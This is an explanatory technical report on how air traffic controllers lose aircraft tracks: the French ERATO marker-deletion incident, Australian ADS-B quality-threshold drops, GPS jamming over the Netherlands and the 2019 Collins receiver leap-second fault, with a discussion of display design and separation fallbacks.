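Both controllers had practised a transponder failure in a simulator within the previous eight months. The planner told investigators that he had instinctively deleted the marker in that exercise too. He was also in charge of the centre's training plan, so he probably knew the procedure.

The centre's checklist for a complete transponder failure included an instruction not to delete the marker. But controllers would normally open the checklist only after recognising the failure, and the marker was one of the main ways to recognise it. The classroom training also began with a failure that someone had already identified.

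DSNA, the French air navigation service provider, told BEA about two similar losses at the same centre. In May 2017, an aircraft had no track for 27 minutes. In June 2023, the track was recovered 17 minutes after the first warnings. Controllers had deleted the marker within seconds in both cases. The frequency list in the June case contained 13 flights, which BEA considers a sign of heavy workload. Boredom and fatigue may have contributed to the July incident, but the June case shows that controllers can also delete a marker when they are busy.

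The centre responded each time with written reminders. Both controllers involved in July knew about the June reminder, which required them to analyse every warning even though some might be irrelevant. After the July incident, the centre also revised its working methods and changed the training to explain the different kinds of marker. These changes could help controllers understand the display, but they did not reduce the number of irrelevant markers.

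A technical change would have addressed the cause more directly. The western centre had asked for a way to tell relevant markers from irrelevant ones, but DSNA's central offices proposed rejecting the request because they planned no further changes to ERATO before its replacement. This saved work on a system near the end of its life but left the same warning in use in two centres for several more years.

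DSNA had also recognised, in its safety study for ERATO, that controllers could forget a flight after its track disappeared, and that deleting a marker could make this more likely. The study relied on controllers to scan the whole sector, check each other's work and notice the flight in the frequency list. It treated missed markers as outside the scope of the change because they had also occurred with paper strips. But the study found that paper strips were in some respects a better memory aid than the new interface, so removing the strips had made the marker more important.

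DSNA could not say how often its controllers deleted markers without checking. It learned of such cases only when staff reported them, and a controller who never realises that a flight was missing is unlikely to report it. DSNA could get a more reliable count from screen recordings by comparing each deleted marker with the frequency list at that moment to see how many concerned an aircraft still under control.

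### Why the other safeguards did not work

Short-term conflict alert compares aircraft tracks in pairs, so six tracks give 15 pairs. If one track disappears, the software checks the remaining 10 pairs as usual. BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 737 registered EC-NGC operated by Albastar* confirms that the alert could not detect or monitor the 737. The absence of an alert could therefore mean either that two aircraft were safely apart or that the software had not compared them. ERATO's "F" at least marked the loss of its own prediction tools. A conflict alert needs a similar indication for each aircraft it cannot check.

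A faulty transistor had cut the power that the 737's transponder needed to transmit, but the transponder could still receive. The 737's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) kept working and displayed the Embraer as a white diamond. The 737's pilots received no alert and no instruction from a controller, so they assumed that the separation was adequate. The Embraer's TCAS received no transmissions from the 737's transponder, so it did not display the 737.

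EUROCONTROL simulated the flight paths with a working transponder and found that neither aircraft would have received a TCAS alert, because TCAS responds to a predicted collision threat, not to the loss of 5-mile separation. The incident did not test whether TCAS could have prevented a collision. If the aircraft had been on a closer course, the 737's TCAS could still have issued a climb or descend instruction, but it could not have coordinated the manoeuvre with the Embraer.

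The partial failure also gave the 737's crew less warning than a complete one would have. A complete failure would have removed nearby traffic from their displays and produced a "TCAS FAIL" message in front of them. In this case, the only indication may have been an amber "ATC FAIL" light on a panel between the seats, outside both pilots' normal field of view. The light made no sound and did not trigger the aircraft's main caution lights. The pilots did not see it, and BEA could not prove that it came on during the flight, although tests confirmed that the transponder sent the signal to turn it on.

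Current European rules for large aircraft require such alerts to reach at least two senses, for example sight and hearing. The rules did not apply to this 737 because its design predates them, and fitting a new model of transponder did not change that. BEA recommended that EASA specify cockpit alerts for transponder failures on all categories of aircraft. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes a new task to bring the alerting systems of large aircraft already in service as close as possible to the current standard. The task could cover lights like the one in the 737, depending on what EASA considers possible.

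The crew's last opportunity to reveal the problem was at BALAN, where European rules required them to report their position. They did not call because the controller had not asked them to. About ten French airline pilots told BEA that they too report only when asked. Cockpit navigation displays generally do not distinguish compulsory reporting points from others, and more calls would crowd the radio frequency.

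A call at BALAN would have given the controllers only 2 minutes and 9 seconds before the aircraft came within 5 miles of each other. That might have been enough, since radar contact returned about a minute and a half after the 737's crew called on the emergency frequency at 08:53:24. But in the 2017 case, recovery took five minutes from the first radio contact. An earlier reporting point would have been more useful, and so would a rule requiring the tactical controller to speak to a crew before sending them into the next sector.

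### What primary radar could add

The military control centre at Cinq-Mars-la-Pile still had a primary radar picture of the area. As the 737 approached a restricted zone, a controller there noticed, unprompted, that the aircraft's echo had no transponder code. At 08:48:38 the controller gave the supervisor of the south-western civil centre the aircraft's position and destination.

That was almost two minutes before the loss of separation. But the sector's tactical controller did not start calling the 737 until 08:50:47, and its crew were still on the western centre's frequency. The Embraer was on the right frequency, and turning it might have kept the two aircraft at least 5 miles apart, but without the 737 on his screen, the controller would not have known which way to turn it. Primary radar had detected the 737 in time, but the information had to pass through a telephone call and a supervisor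 before it reached the tactical controller.

A primary radar feed on the civil controllers' own screens could remove that delay, and might have kept the 737's track on display. BEA's *Serious incident to the planes Airbus A321 registered PH-YHC operated by Transavia*, which covers a loss of separation in April 2025, lists controllers' access to primary radar among the subjects still under investigation. The feed would also show extra echoes from aircraft and objects that do not concern the controller, and these could become a new source of nuisance warnings.

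Seven months before the Albastar incident, EASA's safety bulletin *Loss of Air Traffic Control Tracking on Boeing 787 Aeroplanes* (2022) reported a growing number of cases in which transponder faults reduced a 787's track to primary radar only. Under some conditions, the track then disappeared completely. These faults were different from the extrapolation fault of 2014 and 2015.

The crews of these 787s did not know that their transponders were failing. Conflict alerts could stop working correctly even while the aircraft's symbol was still on the controller's screen. EASA advised controllers to tell the crew about the loss and ask them to select the other transponder, which normally restored the track. The advice was not mandatory, because the agency did not consider the fault an unsafe condition. EASA described the effects mainly as extra work and distraction for controllers.

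That assessment is reasonable if controllers notice the change. The advice is for a controller who has already seen the loss, so it would not have helped the two in France, who had not understood what the marker meant. It did match the eventual solution, since the 737's track returned when the crew selected their second transponder.

Changing transponders does not always work. EASA (2025) warns that it may be impossible after a failure of DRAIMS, an integrated radio-management system on some Airbus aircraft, and that it would not correct the underlying fault. BEA's *Interim report on three incidents* (2025) covers Airbus flights between September 2024 and April 2025 that lost transponders and collision avoidance and also had radio problems. In such a case, a controller may be unable to restore the track or give the aircraft instructions reliably, and may have to move the other aircraft instead.

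### The replacement display, 4-FLIGHT

DSNA is replacing ERATO with 4-FLIGHT, a system built by Thales. Three of its five en-route centres were using it by the end of 2025, and DSNA planned to introduce it at the western and south-western centres from 2026. When an aircraft's track disappears, 4-FLIGHT divides the information that ERATO combined in one marker:

- An amber marker stays at the last known position if the system had matched the track to a flight plan. A grey marker appears if it had not.
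- A label with a blue frame shows where the aircraft should be according to its flight plan. The label keeps moving along the planned route.
- A window called the Lost List opens and gives details of the flight.

The colours solve part of the ERATO problem by letting a controller distinguish a known flight from an unidentified track without reading a separate window. The fixed marker records where the flight was last measured, in case of a search. The moving label reminds controllers that the flight still exists, and could warn the next sector that it may be approaching. In the Albastar incident, such a label might have crossed the boundary near BALAN at about the same time as the aircraft.

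But its position would not have been precise enough to separate the aircraft. If the flight-plan estimate of ground speed was wrong by only 10 knots, the error after 20.9 minutes would be

10 × 20.9 / 60 ≈ 3.5 nautical miles,

which is more than the distance at which the two aircraft passed. The label would also have followed the wrong route if nobody had entered the shortcut to BALAN. Controllers could also mistake it for the real aircraft, as they did with the virtual Air France 447 in Dakar. The blue frame reduces this risk only if controllers remember what it means.

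The two symbols also move apart over time. At 450 knots they would be 75 nautical miles apart after 10 minutes, and the amber marker might be outside the part of the map the controller was viewing. If the controller deletes the marker, the last measured position disappears from the map while the planned one remains. DSNA identified this danger in its safety study for 4-FLIGHT, which instructs controllers to match the flight to a track again before they acknowledge the marker. A safer design would keep the marker until the system had a new track or the controller had recorded another resolution.

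Experience with 4-FLIGHT suggests that controllers can become as used to the new symbols as they were to the old ones. In August 2023, a transponder failed on an aircraft in the south-eastern centre's airspace. The amber marker, the blue label and the Lost List all appeared as intended. The tactical controller had forgotten the flight and acknowledged the marker shortly afterwards. About 15 minutes after the label appeared, the crew called to ask for their next frequency, and the controller then had them switch transponders.

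The centre's analysis suggested that the controller had overlooked the label's colour because so many similar labels had appeared before. Such labels also appeared for delayed aircraft and aircraft taking off. In a message to its staff, the centre acknowledged that there were too many unnecessary labels and too many flights in the Lost List. It also described a July 2023 case in which a pilot's error with a transponder code had left a flight without a track for 20 minutes, despite the same warnings.

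DSNA has since modified 4-FLIGHT and is introducing the changes centre by centre. Two cases are too few to tell whether 4-FLIGHT is safer than ERATO, particularly without a count of the losses that controllers handled correctly. But they show that separate symbols are not enough if most of them still need no action. The number of unnecessary warnings per real loss would measure progress better than the number of ways the system can display a loss.

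### The recommendation on warning controllers

BEA found that European specifications for ground systems required a visual or audible alert to controllers for events such as an equipment malfunction, but set no standard for its appearance or urgency. In recommendation FRAN-2025-010, it asked EASA to develop detailed specifications that would improve warnings about lost radar tracks and help controllers detect and respond to them. It proposed that EASA do this under RMT.0744, an existing rulemaking task set up in EASA's *Regular update of the Detailed Specifications for ATM/ANS equipment* to keep the rules for ground equipment current.

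The recommendation leaves the design to EASA. A brighter symbol or a sound would improve the brief warnings that both controllers missed, but could make the nuisance problem worse if every irrelevant military track also triggered it. The south-western centre was working on a more selective alarm that would sound at a control position only when the lost track concerned that position. DSNA had not approved this tool nationally when its safety committee discussed it in February 2024.

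The French cases support at least two requirements. The system should give a distinct warning when the missing aircraft is still on the controller's frequency, and controllers should not be able to remove that warning with one click. Manufacturers could test both requirements with recorded traffic before a system enters service. They could also limit the number of irrelevant warnings per hour, although the French cases do not show what that limit should be.

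The investigators sent the recommendation to EASA on 10 December 2025, according to BEA's *Recommendations 2025* (2025). Its table lists exchanges with the agency as ongoing and gives no date for a reply.

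## ADS-B tracks dropped where there is no radar: Australia, 2024–2025

Over central and northern Australia, the ground system rejected positions broadcast by some Airbus A350s and A380s because the aircraft had rated the accuracy of those positions at zero. The positions may have been correct. These aircraft kept broadcasting, unlike in the French incident, where a transponder stopped transmitting. Much of this airspace has no radar, so controllers there had no other surveillance of the aircraft.

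### How the Airbus tracks disappeared

Australia described the track losses in a paper to ICAO in June 2025. They lasted from several minutes to 45 minutes and mainly affected the A350-900, with some cases on the A350-1000 and A380. On 18 May 2024, the track of Singapore Airlines flight 242 was missing for about 30 minutes. An airliner at 480 knots covers 240 nautical miles in that time.

Airbus's initial explanation involves two units on the aircraft. With the ground system's response, the sequence is:

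1. The signal from a GPS satellite degrades, possibly because of a disturbance in the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere.
2. The air data inertial reference unit, which supplies the aircraft's position, flags that satellite as degraded.
3. The aircraft's surveillance system sets NACp, the accuracy indicator, to zero, even if the position is still considered valid.
4. The ground system finds that NACp is below its threshold and discards the report. The tracker receives nothing and drops the track.

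Airbus called the interaction between the two units the most likely cause, so it was not yet a confirmed one.

The pattern of losses fits this explanation. Tracks for several A350s and A380s in different places sometimes dropped at the same time, while nearby aircraft were unaffected. Local jamming would probably have affected those aircraft too. ICAO's *ADS-B Implementation and Operations Guidance Document* (2022) advises controllers to ask nearby aircraft whether they have the same problem. Here the answer would have suggested an isolated equipment failure, even if the track of another A350 hundreds of miles away had also dropped. Comparing losses by aircraft type across the country would have revealed more.

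The fault changed only a quality value in the ADS-B messages, so the transponder should still have answered radar and other aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment. If so, the aircraft would have reappeared normally when it reached radar coverage.

Airbus installed a monitoring update across the A350 fleet in September 2024 and planned to use the findings in future versions of both units. The June 2025 paper gives no date for a fix. Australia's later ICAO paper, *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Related Events in Australia* (2026), covers three other events and does not mention the Airbus fault.

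### Older receivers and a Korean signal

From early 2024, a different fault caused intermittent track losses, particularly over Australia's west coast. It affected aircraft with a FreeFlight Systems 1203C satellite receiver, including Fokker 100 jets and smaller Beechcraft turboprops.

The cause was South Korea's satellite-based augmentation system, KASS. Such systems broadcast GPS corrections and limits on the remaining error. FreeFlight had designed the receiver around the American, European, Japanese and Indian systems. When South Korea activated KASS, the signal also reached Australia, far outside the area for which it had been validated. The receiver could misread the system's Type 27 message, which describes how much users in different regions should trust the corrections. When it did, it calculated too large a horizontal protection limit, the radius within which the true position should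 lie. The aircraft therefore broadcast a value indicating poor position quality, and the ground system dropped the track.

A new navigation service in Korea had therefore removed surveillance in Australia, with no change to the aircraft or the ground stations. FreeFlight Systems developed a software fix with CASA and Airservices Australia. AIN's *FreeFlight Adds to GNSS Nav Support in 1203C Receiver* (October 2024) reported that an upgrade with KASS support was available. Operators were still installing the fix in June 2025. FreeFlight promoted the upgrade mainly for its recovery from spoofing, so operators might not have realised that it also prevented lost tracks.

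### Where to set the threshold

CASA's *Manual of Standards Part 172* (2023) allows controllers to use ADS-B only if the quality of the data is demonstrably suitable for the purpose. It leaves the numerical threshold to the service provider. ICAO considers data with a protection limit above 2 nautical miles unlikely to be as good as radar for 5-mile separation.

Simple geometry shows why the limit cannot be much looser. If two aircraft have containment radii R₁ and R₂, then

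smallest true distance = displayed distance − R₁ − R₂.

| Radius for aircraft 1 | Radius for aircraft 2 | Smallest true distance when 5 NM apart on the display |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 NM | 0.2 NM | 4.6 NM |
| 2 NM | 0.2 NM | 2.8 NM |
| 2 NM | 2 NM | 1.0 NM |
| 2.5 NM | 2.5 NM | 0 NM |

With a loose threshold, two aircraft that look properly separated could be dangerously close. But a strict threshold can discard useful data. Suppose it rejects any radius above 0.2 miles, the minimum standard for the aircraft's equipment, and the radius rises to 0.3 miles. The controller loses a position that was probably good to within 0.3 miles. A minute later, an aircraft flying at 480 knots could be 8 miles from its last accepted position.

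A looser threshold might have kept some of the aircraft with FreeFlight receivers on the screen, because a protection limit can grow gradually. It would not have helped with the Airbus fault, in which NACp went straight to zero, the lowest value. The system could have kept those tracks only by accepting reports with no stated accuracy.

A system that accepted every zero quality indicator would readmit aircraft already known to broadcast misleading positions. Under the ICAO guidance, an aircraft with non-compliant ADS-B equipment may fly if it permanently transmits zero for one of the main quality indicators, which counts as switching the equipment off. The guidance recommends that ground systems discard such data.

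New Zealand's experience also shows that a zero can be justified. The transponder model there that often sent zeros for accuracy and integrity was still uncorrected in March 2026. According to ICAO, however, its manufacturer's analysis suggested that the units had no GPS fix for part or all of the flight. The Airbus zeros, by contrast, accompanied positions that may have been valid. A ground system cannot distinguish these cases by the zero alone. It would need other evidence, such as signal arrival times or perhaps a NIC value that remained normal.

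A trajectory predictor that receives only the accepted reports has the same gap in its data whether the aircraft has stopped transmitting or the ground system has rejected its messages. The ground system should pass on the reason for the gap, even if it withholds the position.

### Alternatives to dropping the track

A system can show a doubtful position with a different symbol. In New Zealand, an aircraft with zero-quality data in ADS-B-only airspace appears as a yellow starfish. Where radar or multilateration also covers the aircraft, the controller gets a separate alert about degraded ADS-B data. The controller still knows the aircraft exists and roughly where it should be, but may get used to the symbol, as controllers did to the markers in France. In New Zealand, 162 transponders had produced the fault repeatedly, so the symbol may appear often.

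Australia already had a display that graded ADS-B positions. Airservices Australia's *National ATS Procedures Manual* (2019) describes a four-bladed propeller symbol for positions that controllers could use for surveillance services, and a three-bladed one for a lower class. Controllers had to apply procedural separation to aircraft with the three-bladed symbol. In 2024, reports with a NACp of zero evidently did not qualify even for the lower class, since the tracks disappeared.

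Wider surveillance separation would preserve more capacity. In the table above, two aircraft displayed 5 miles apart, each with a radius of 0.2 miles, are at least 4.6 miles apart. If one radius grew to 2 miles, a displayed distance of 6.8 miles would give the same protection, so a 7-mile minimum might be enough. US terminal displays already use this principle when they prompt controllers to change from 3 miles to 5. But the method needs a trustworthy limit on the error, and a NACp of zero does not provide one. Each additional minimum would also need its own safety assessment and give controllers another rule to apply under pressure.

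The remaining option is to display the position but forbid its use for surveillance separation, the compromise suggested earlier for the Boeing 787. ICAO describes a similar arrangement for data shared between countries, where lower-quality data support awareness and automatic alerts while controllers separate aircraft procedurally. Displaying the position this way requires as much airspace as dropping the track, and a false position would carry the same dangers as it did with the 787. But it lets the controller compare the pilot's reports with the broadcast position and makes the aircraft harder to forget.

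For the Airbus fault, this last option seems better than dropping the track completely. The controller must use procedural separation either way, so a clearly marked position adds information without requiring more space between aircraft. The argument is weaker for an aircraft with a history of false positions, which the system should continue to exclude. Australia went further by continuing to separate 787s by ADS-B, but those aircraft's positions were normally correct.

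### From ADS-B to procedural separation

When a track drops and no other sensor covers the area, the controller must rely on reports from the aircraft. The sequence below combines Airservices Australia's 2019 procedures with ICAO's guidance. The distances assume 480 knots, and the order of the separation steps is based on how long each takes.

1. The tracker coasts and then drops the track, typically after the aircraft has flown 2 to 4 miles without an accepted report.
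2. A symbol based on the flight plan or on ADS-C reports replaces the ADS-B symbol. The system keeps the last displayed level beside it.
3. The controller tells the crew that identification is lost, and asks them to restart the transponder or select the other one.
4. The controller obtains the aircraft's position, level and estimated time at the next reporting point, by voice or data link.
5. If another aircraft is too close for procedural separation, the controller moves one of them to a different level. A 1,000-foot change at 1,000 feet per minute takes one minute, or 8 miles of flight.
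6. The controller establishes the larger horizontal spacing if the aircraft need to share a level again.
7. A manager decides whether the flight can continue in controlled airspace. If not, the controller gives it a new clearance to leave.

Restarting the transponder is quick and would help with a faulty transmitter, but it would probably not fix the Airbus fault, because the degraded satellite signal would still trigger the same response.

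Controllers may use the level in step 2 for vertical separation if they verified the displayed level with the crew beforehand. This is reasonable for an aircraft in level flight. But the system fills the field for pilot-reported levels with the last measured level, a form of forward filling. If the aircraft was climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, the value would be 1,000 feet too low after 40 seconds. A new report from the pilot should replace it as soon as possible.

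Vertical separation has to come first because horizontal spacing takes too long to build. Suppose two aircraft are 5 miles apart on the same route and level, and the controller needs 50. If the rear aircraft slows by 20 knots, adding the other 45 miles will take 2 hours and 15 minutes, three times as long as the longest Airbus outage. Turning an aircraft off the route could create space faster, but the controller would have to plan the turn from reports and cleared routes.

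When acceptable ADS-B reports return, the controller must identify the aircraft again before using 5-mile separation. If the quality value keeps switching between acceptable and zero, it would be sensible to require a period of stable data first, because the controller might otherwise reduce the spacing just before the data is lost again.

### How reliable the replacement reports are

Airservices Australia's *ADS-B Flight Operations Information Package* shows a display with both measured ADS-B positions and positions that a computer has predicted from pilots' reports. Between reports, the predicted positions depend on estimated speed and route.

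ADS-C reports may also be far apart. According to Airservices Australia's *PANS ATM* (2025), which lists the country's differences from ICAO's procedures, Australia allows up to 24 minutes between periodic reports when controllers use 50-mile separation. This applies to aircraft approved to navigate to within 10 or 4 miles. In 24 minutes, an aircraft at 480 knots flies 192 miles. If its estimated speed is wrong by 10 knots, its predicted position is wrong by 4 miles by then. That error is small compared with a 50-mile minimum but would take up most of a 5-mile one.

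In the Airbus cases, these reports were probably accurate because the aircraft could still compute a valid position. The small aircraft with the FreeFlight receiver are less likely to carry ADS-C, so their controllers would have relied more on voice. In remote and oceanic airspace, voice contact may be by high-frequency radio. *GNSS interference* (Elich and Kapoor, 2026), a paper from Airservices Australia, warns that this contact can be slow to establish and depends on radio conditions and whether an operator is available.

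Reports sent over a satellite link may not be independent either. In one of the events that Australia described in July 2026, aircraft that had encountered satellite-navigation interference elsewhere sent ADS-C reports and text messages with a five-minute timing error. Some messages appeared to have timestamps later than their arrival times. According to ICAO, no separation problem resulted. But at 480 knots, an unnoticed five-minute error could shift an aircraft's calculated position by 40 miles, most of the 50-mile separation minimum. The ground system should therefore compare a report's timestamp with its arrival time before using the report in a prediction.

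### The cost in capacity

The table shows the theoretical effect on one route at one level, with every aircraft flying at 480 knots. The last column includes the space both ahead of and behind one aircraft. The 10-minute spacing is the example of procedural separation used earlier.

| Separation | Distance | Most aircraft per hour | Route reserved around one aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B | 5 NM | 96 | 10 NM |
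| Procedural, with ADS-C | 50 NM | About 10 | 100 NM |
| Procedural, by time | 10 min, or 80 NM | 6 | 160 NM |

Actual capacity losses are smaller, because traffic over central Australia is far below 96 aircraft an hour on one route and level. When only one aircraft loses ADS-B, the larger minimum applies only to pairs that include it, and the others can stay 5 miles apart. Moving that aircraft to a spare level may remove most of the delay, although it may burn more fuel there. Delay grows quickly if several tracks drop in the same sector.

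Workload may be the tighter limit, because the controller has to obtain reports, update estimates and coordinate with the next sector while still handling normal traffic. Elich and Kapoor recommend simulator exercises in which several aircraft suddenly lose ADS-B and ADS-C while others are unaffected, followed by regular competency checks. The exercises would also test the assumption in EUROCONTROL's safety study that controllers can change to procedural separation without losing control of the traffic.

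Elich and Kapoor also found that staff often recorded satellite interference as a general equipment failure, which hid how common the interference was. Staff could make the opposite mistake with the Airbus fault, because several aircraft losing ADS-B at once can look like interference. If ground systems kept the rejected messages with their quality values, investigators could distinguish the fault from interference and measure how often the threshold had caused the loss.

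## Many aircraft losing satellite positions at once: jamming and receiver faults

The Airbus fault in Australia caused controllers to lose tracks hundreds of miles apart, but did not affect neighbouring aircraft of other types. Radio interference with satellite navigation, by contrast, can degrade the ADS-B reports of dozens of aircraft of any type in one region within minutes. Controllers can then track those aircraft accurately only if they have other sensors that work without satellite signals.

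### What interference does to an ADS-B message

Jamming means transmitting a strong radio signal on satellite-navigation frequencies. The satellites' signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a jammer can drown them out and leave the receiver unable to compute a position. Spoofing means transmitting counterfeit satellite signals, from which the receiver computes a wrong position or time. Crews usually notice jamming at once because equipment stops working, according to EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), but they may take longer to detect spoofing.

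The table shows what a ground station is likely to receive. It draws on *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference*, guidance published in April by CANSO (2026), the trade body for air navigation services, and on how receivers calculate their quality values.

| Part of the message | Weak jamming | Strong jamming | Spoofing that the receiver accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | Present but less accurate | Missing | False |
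| NIC and NACp | Fall | Zero, or no position to describe | May fall or stay high |
| Pressure altitude | Normal | Normal | Normal |

The quality values can stay high during spoofing because the receiver calculates them from the same counterfeit signals as the position.

ADS-B uses only satellite positions, so an airliner that loses them can still follow its route accurately using inertial sensors and ground beacons while broadcasting no usable position. CANSO recommends new standards that would let ADS-B use positions from distance-measuring equipment (DME), a network of ground beacons, during jamming.

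Spoofing can also make separate aircraft appear to converge. Counterfeit signals from a single antenna give every receiver that accepts them the same position, because a receiver further away gets all the signals later by the same amount and treats that delay as an error in its own clock.

After interference, some aircraft cannot use satellite navigation for the rest of the flight, so a tracker should not treat an aircraft's positions as reliable again just because the aircraft has left the affected area.

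### Twenty minutes over the Netherlands

On the evening of 9 November 2026, interference disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands, the North Sea, eastern England and north-western Germany. The data analyst John Wiseman reconstructed the event from aircraft tracking data and put it between 18:08 and 18:27 local time, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026).

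Crews' reports came later. The Dutch infrastructure ministry told Hart van Nederland, in *Kees ontdekt grote GPS-blackout*, that seven aircraft reported problems between 18:15 and 18:30. Among them, according to Infostart's *Több tucat utasszállító gépnél lépett fel váratlan navigációs zavar egyszerre* (2026), a KLM crew reported the failure of both satellite systems at 18:19, and a Lufthansa crew reported its first failure at 18:21 and its second soon afterwards. By Wiseman's timing, controllers received no pilot reports for at least the first seven minutes. A ground system that monitored NIC values could have raised an alarm sooner.

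The counts of affected aircraft differ widely.

| Aircraft | What the figure counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 | Degraded navigation in tracking data | Wiseman |
| About 50 | GPS disruption in tracking data | GPSwise, an interference-monitoring site |
| 7 | Problems that crews approaching Schiphol reported | LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control service |

The GPSwise figure comes from IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). The two tracking-data counts may cover different areas or use different thresholds, which are easy to confuse. EASA's monitoring uses a NIC of 7, a radius of 0.2 nautical miles, as the boundary between good and bad. CANSO describes another scale, the Position Integrity Category, on which values below 7 also count as an incident, but a 7 on that scale means 0.6 nautical miles. An aircraft with a radius of 0.4 nautical miles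 would count as affected only under EASA's threshold.

Pilots' reports covered only 9 to 14 percent of the aircraft in the tracking data. LVNL told the newspaper NRC that it had not known of all the problems en route, according to Up in the Sky's *KLM-piloot meldt gps-storing tijdens nadering Schiphol* (2026). Crews in cruise had less reason to report problems, because they could continue on other navigation equipment. The arriving aircraft needed satellite navigation to follow the precise path of a Required Navigation Performance (RNP) approach towards the runway.

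All seven landed safely with extra directions from controllers. The Belgian service, skeyes, pointed out that aircraft in this situation can also use the Instrument Landing System (ILS), which guides them with radio beams from the ground. In its public comments, LVNL discussed navigation and did not mention missing tracks. Its controllers could hardly have directed the aircraft without positions independent of GPS, which probably came from radar or multilateration. Meanwhile, an aircraft spotter in Friesland saw dozens of flights disappear from his tracking equipment.

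LVNL considers jamming the likely cause. Wiseman placed the possible source near sea level, 80 to 110 nautical miles north of the island of Texel. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the wider area, but nobody has shown that any of them carried the transmitter.

The Earth's curvature limits which aircraft a transmitter at sea level can reach. The radio horizon is approximately

d = 1.23√h,

with d in nautical miles and the aircraft's height h in feet. An aircraft at 37,000 feet is within reach at up to 237 nautical miles, but one at 3,000 feet only at up to 67. Schiphol is about 45 miles south of Texel, so a source in the estimated area could directly affect aircraft near the airport only if they were above about 10,000 feet. Either the arriving aircraft lost GPS during the descent and their receivers were slow to recover, or the source was closer than the estimate. A monitoring system should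 therefore compare aircraft by height as well as location, since one at low level may still be sending good positions beneath others that have lost theirs.

### Daily interference, and how Estonia keeps its picture

Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* reports that Benoit Figuet, whose company runs GPSwise, estimated in April 2026 that interference affects around 900 flights a day. By GPSwise's count, the Dutch event involved about 50 aircraft in 20 minutes, nearly 6 percent of that daily total.

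Airline data give a similar figure. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, counts about 1.5 million GPS losses in some 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, an average of about 930 a day. The close match is partly a coincidence, because one flight can lose GPS several times and the data cover only airlines in IATA's programme.

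Most interference occurs near conflict zones, but the Dutch event shows that planning only for known trouble spots is not enough. EASA (2026) ranks regions by the share of each day's aircraft that broadcast a low NIC, averaged over 7 or 30 days. Amsterdam is not among the 49 regions on its 30-day list of 25 November. A 20-minute event has little effect on a monthly average, but it can disrupt every satellite approach in progress. The list is useful for warning airlines about persistent interference, but a region's absence from it does not show that a control centre there can do without a backup.

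Tallinn ranked 13th on the same list. Estonian controllers still have an accurate picture because they use secondary radar and multilateration, the controller Mariliis Õun explained in ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*. When pilots doubt their position, controllers give them headings to fly and then guide them to the ILS. The curve of the Earth keeps the interference away from Tallinn airport itself, which probably helps protect any GPS clocks on the ground there.

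Helen Reinhold of Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that radar mainly covers the Tallinn region and is more limited at low level and in remote areas. The airports at Pärnu and Kärdla have only satellite-based approaches, so aircraft that cannot use them may have to divert to Tallinn.

Controllers also have to help crews more during interference. In one region beside a conflict zone, CANSO counted 2,653 reports of jamming or spoofing in 2024. In about one in five of these (513), the crew could not navigate unaided and needed headings from a controller. EASA advises giving such headings only where radar or another independent source is available and validated, since the aircraft's reported position may be false.

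### Receivers that failed by model: the United States, June 2019

At 00:00 GMT on 9 June 2019, the US government distributed a routine update to the data that GPS satellites broadcast. Two Collins Aerospace receiver models, the GPS-4000S and the GLU-2100, processed it incorrectly. They did not track satellites when switched on, and then failed. AIN's *Pilots, OEMs Dealing with Collins GPS Issue* (2019) quotes the company's letter to operators, which attributed the problem to a software design error in the handling of a leap second, the occasional one-second correction to civil time.

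No leap second was due. In a post to a timekeeping mailing list, *aircraft GPS receivers hit by leap second bug*, tvb (2019) calculated that the date on which Collins expected the receivers to recover was exactly 128 weeks after the previous leap second. GPS transmits the week of a leap second as an 8-bit number, which repeats every 256 weeks. A receiver has to work out whether that week is in the past or the future, which becomes ambiguous at 128 weeks. The timing suggests a software error near that limit.

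Whether an aircraft had the fault depended on its equipment rather than its location. Bombardier said the fault affected a large portion of its CRJ regional jets, according to FlightGlobal's *Collins GPS outage grounds regional flights*. It also affected 14 Hawaiian Airlines Boeing 717s that had recently received new units in an upgrade the FAA required. Delta cancelled more than 100 flights over two days, and total cancellations across airlines reached the hundreds.

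Controllers continued to track the aircraft that were flying. The FAA said its use of radar as well as satellite technology kept them under continuous surveillance. NBAA (2019), the US business aviation association, explained that the transponder received no position for ADS-B but in many cases could still reply to radar. Some cockpits showed the transponder as inoperative, which could make operators think they had lost both ADS-B and radar replies.

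The FAA issued two exemptions so that aircraft could keep flying. One let crews use conventional routes and ground beacons. The other limited affected aircraft to flight level 280 or below, outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft may pass with only 1,000 feet between them. Controllers could still track aircraft by radar, but airlines faced cancellations and less efficient flight levels. Another GPS update on 16 June restored many of the GPS-4000S receivers, though Collins Aerospace (2020) later told customers that some had failed again in June 2020.

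The same receiver model could also give a wrong position without a warning. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rockwell Collins, Inc., Global Positioning Systems* (2021) required action on the GPS-4000S because such an error could mislead a crew during a satellite-guided approach. A design fault shared by many aircraft can therefore produce wrong positions as well as missing ones.

A ground system can distinguish interference from a receiver fault by comparing the share of affected aircraft by area and by type. If position data degrades for 40 of the 50 aircraft in one area within a few minutes, and for few elsewhere, interference is likely. If it degrades for 18 of 20 CRJs across the country but only 1 of 80 other aircraft, a receiver fault is more likely. Knowing the cause helps with planning because the two problems can last for very different lengths of time. The Dutch interference ended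 after about 20 minutes, while the receiver fault lasted a week.

### Sensors that share satellite time

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several systems that a safety calculation treats as independent. Suppose that ADS-B and multilateration are each unavailable for one hour in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable for one hour in a million. Now suppose that a share β of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables both. With p as the chance that one system is unavailable, the chance of losing both is approximately

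βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With a β of only 0.1, this is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the figure that assumes independence. Adding another sensor that depends on the same satellites would do little to reduce it.

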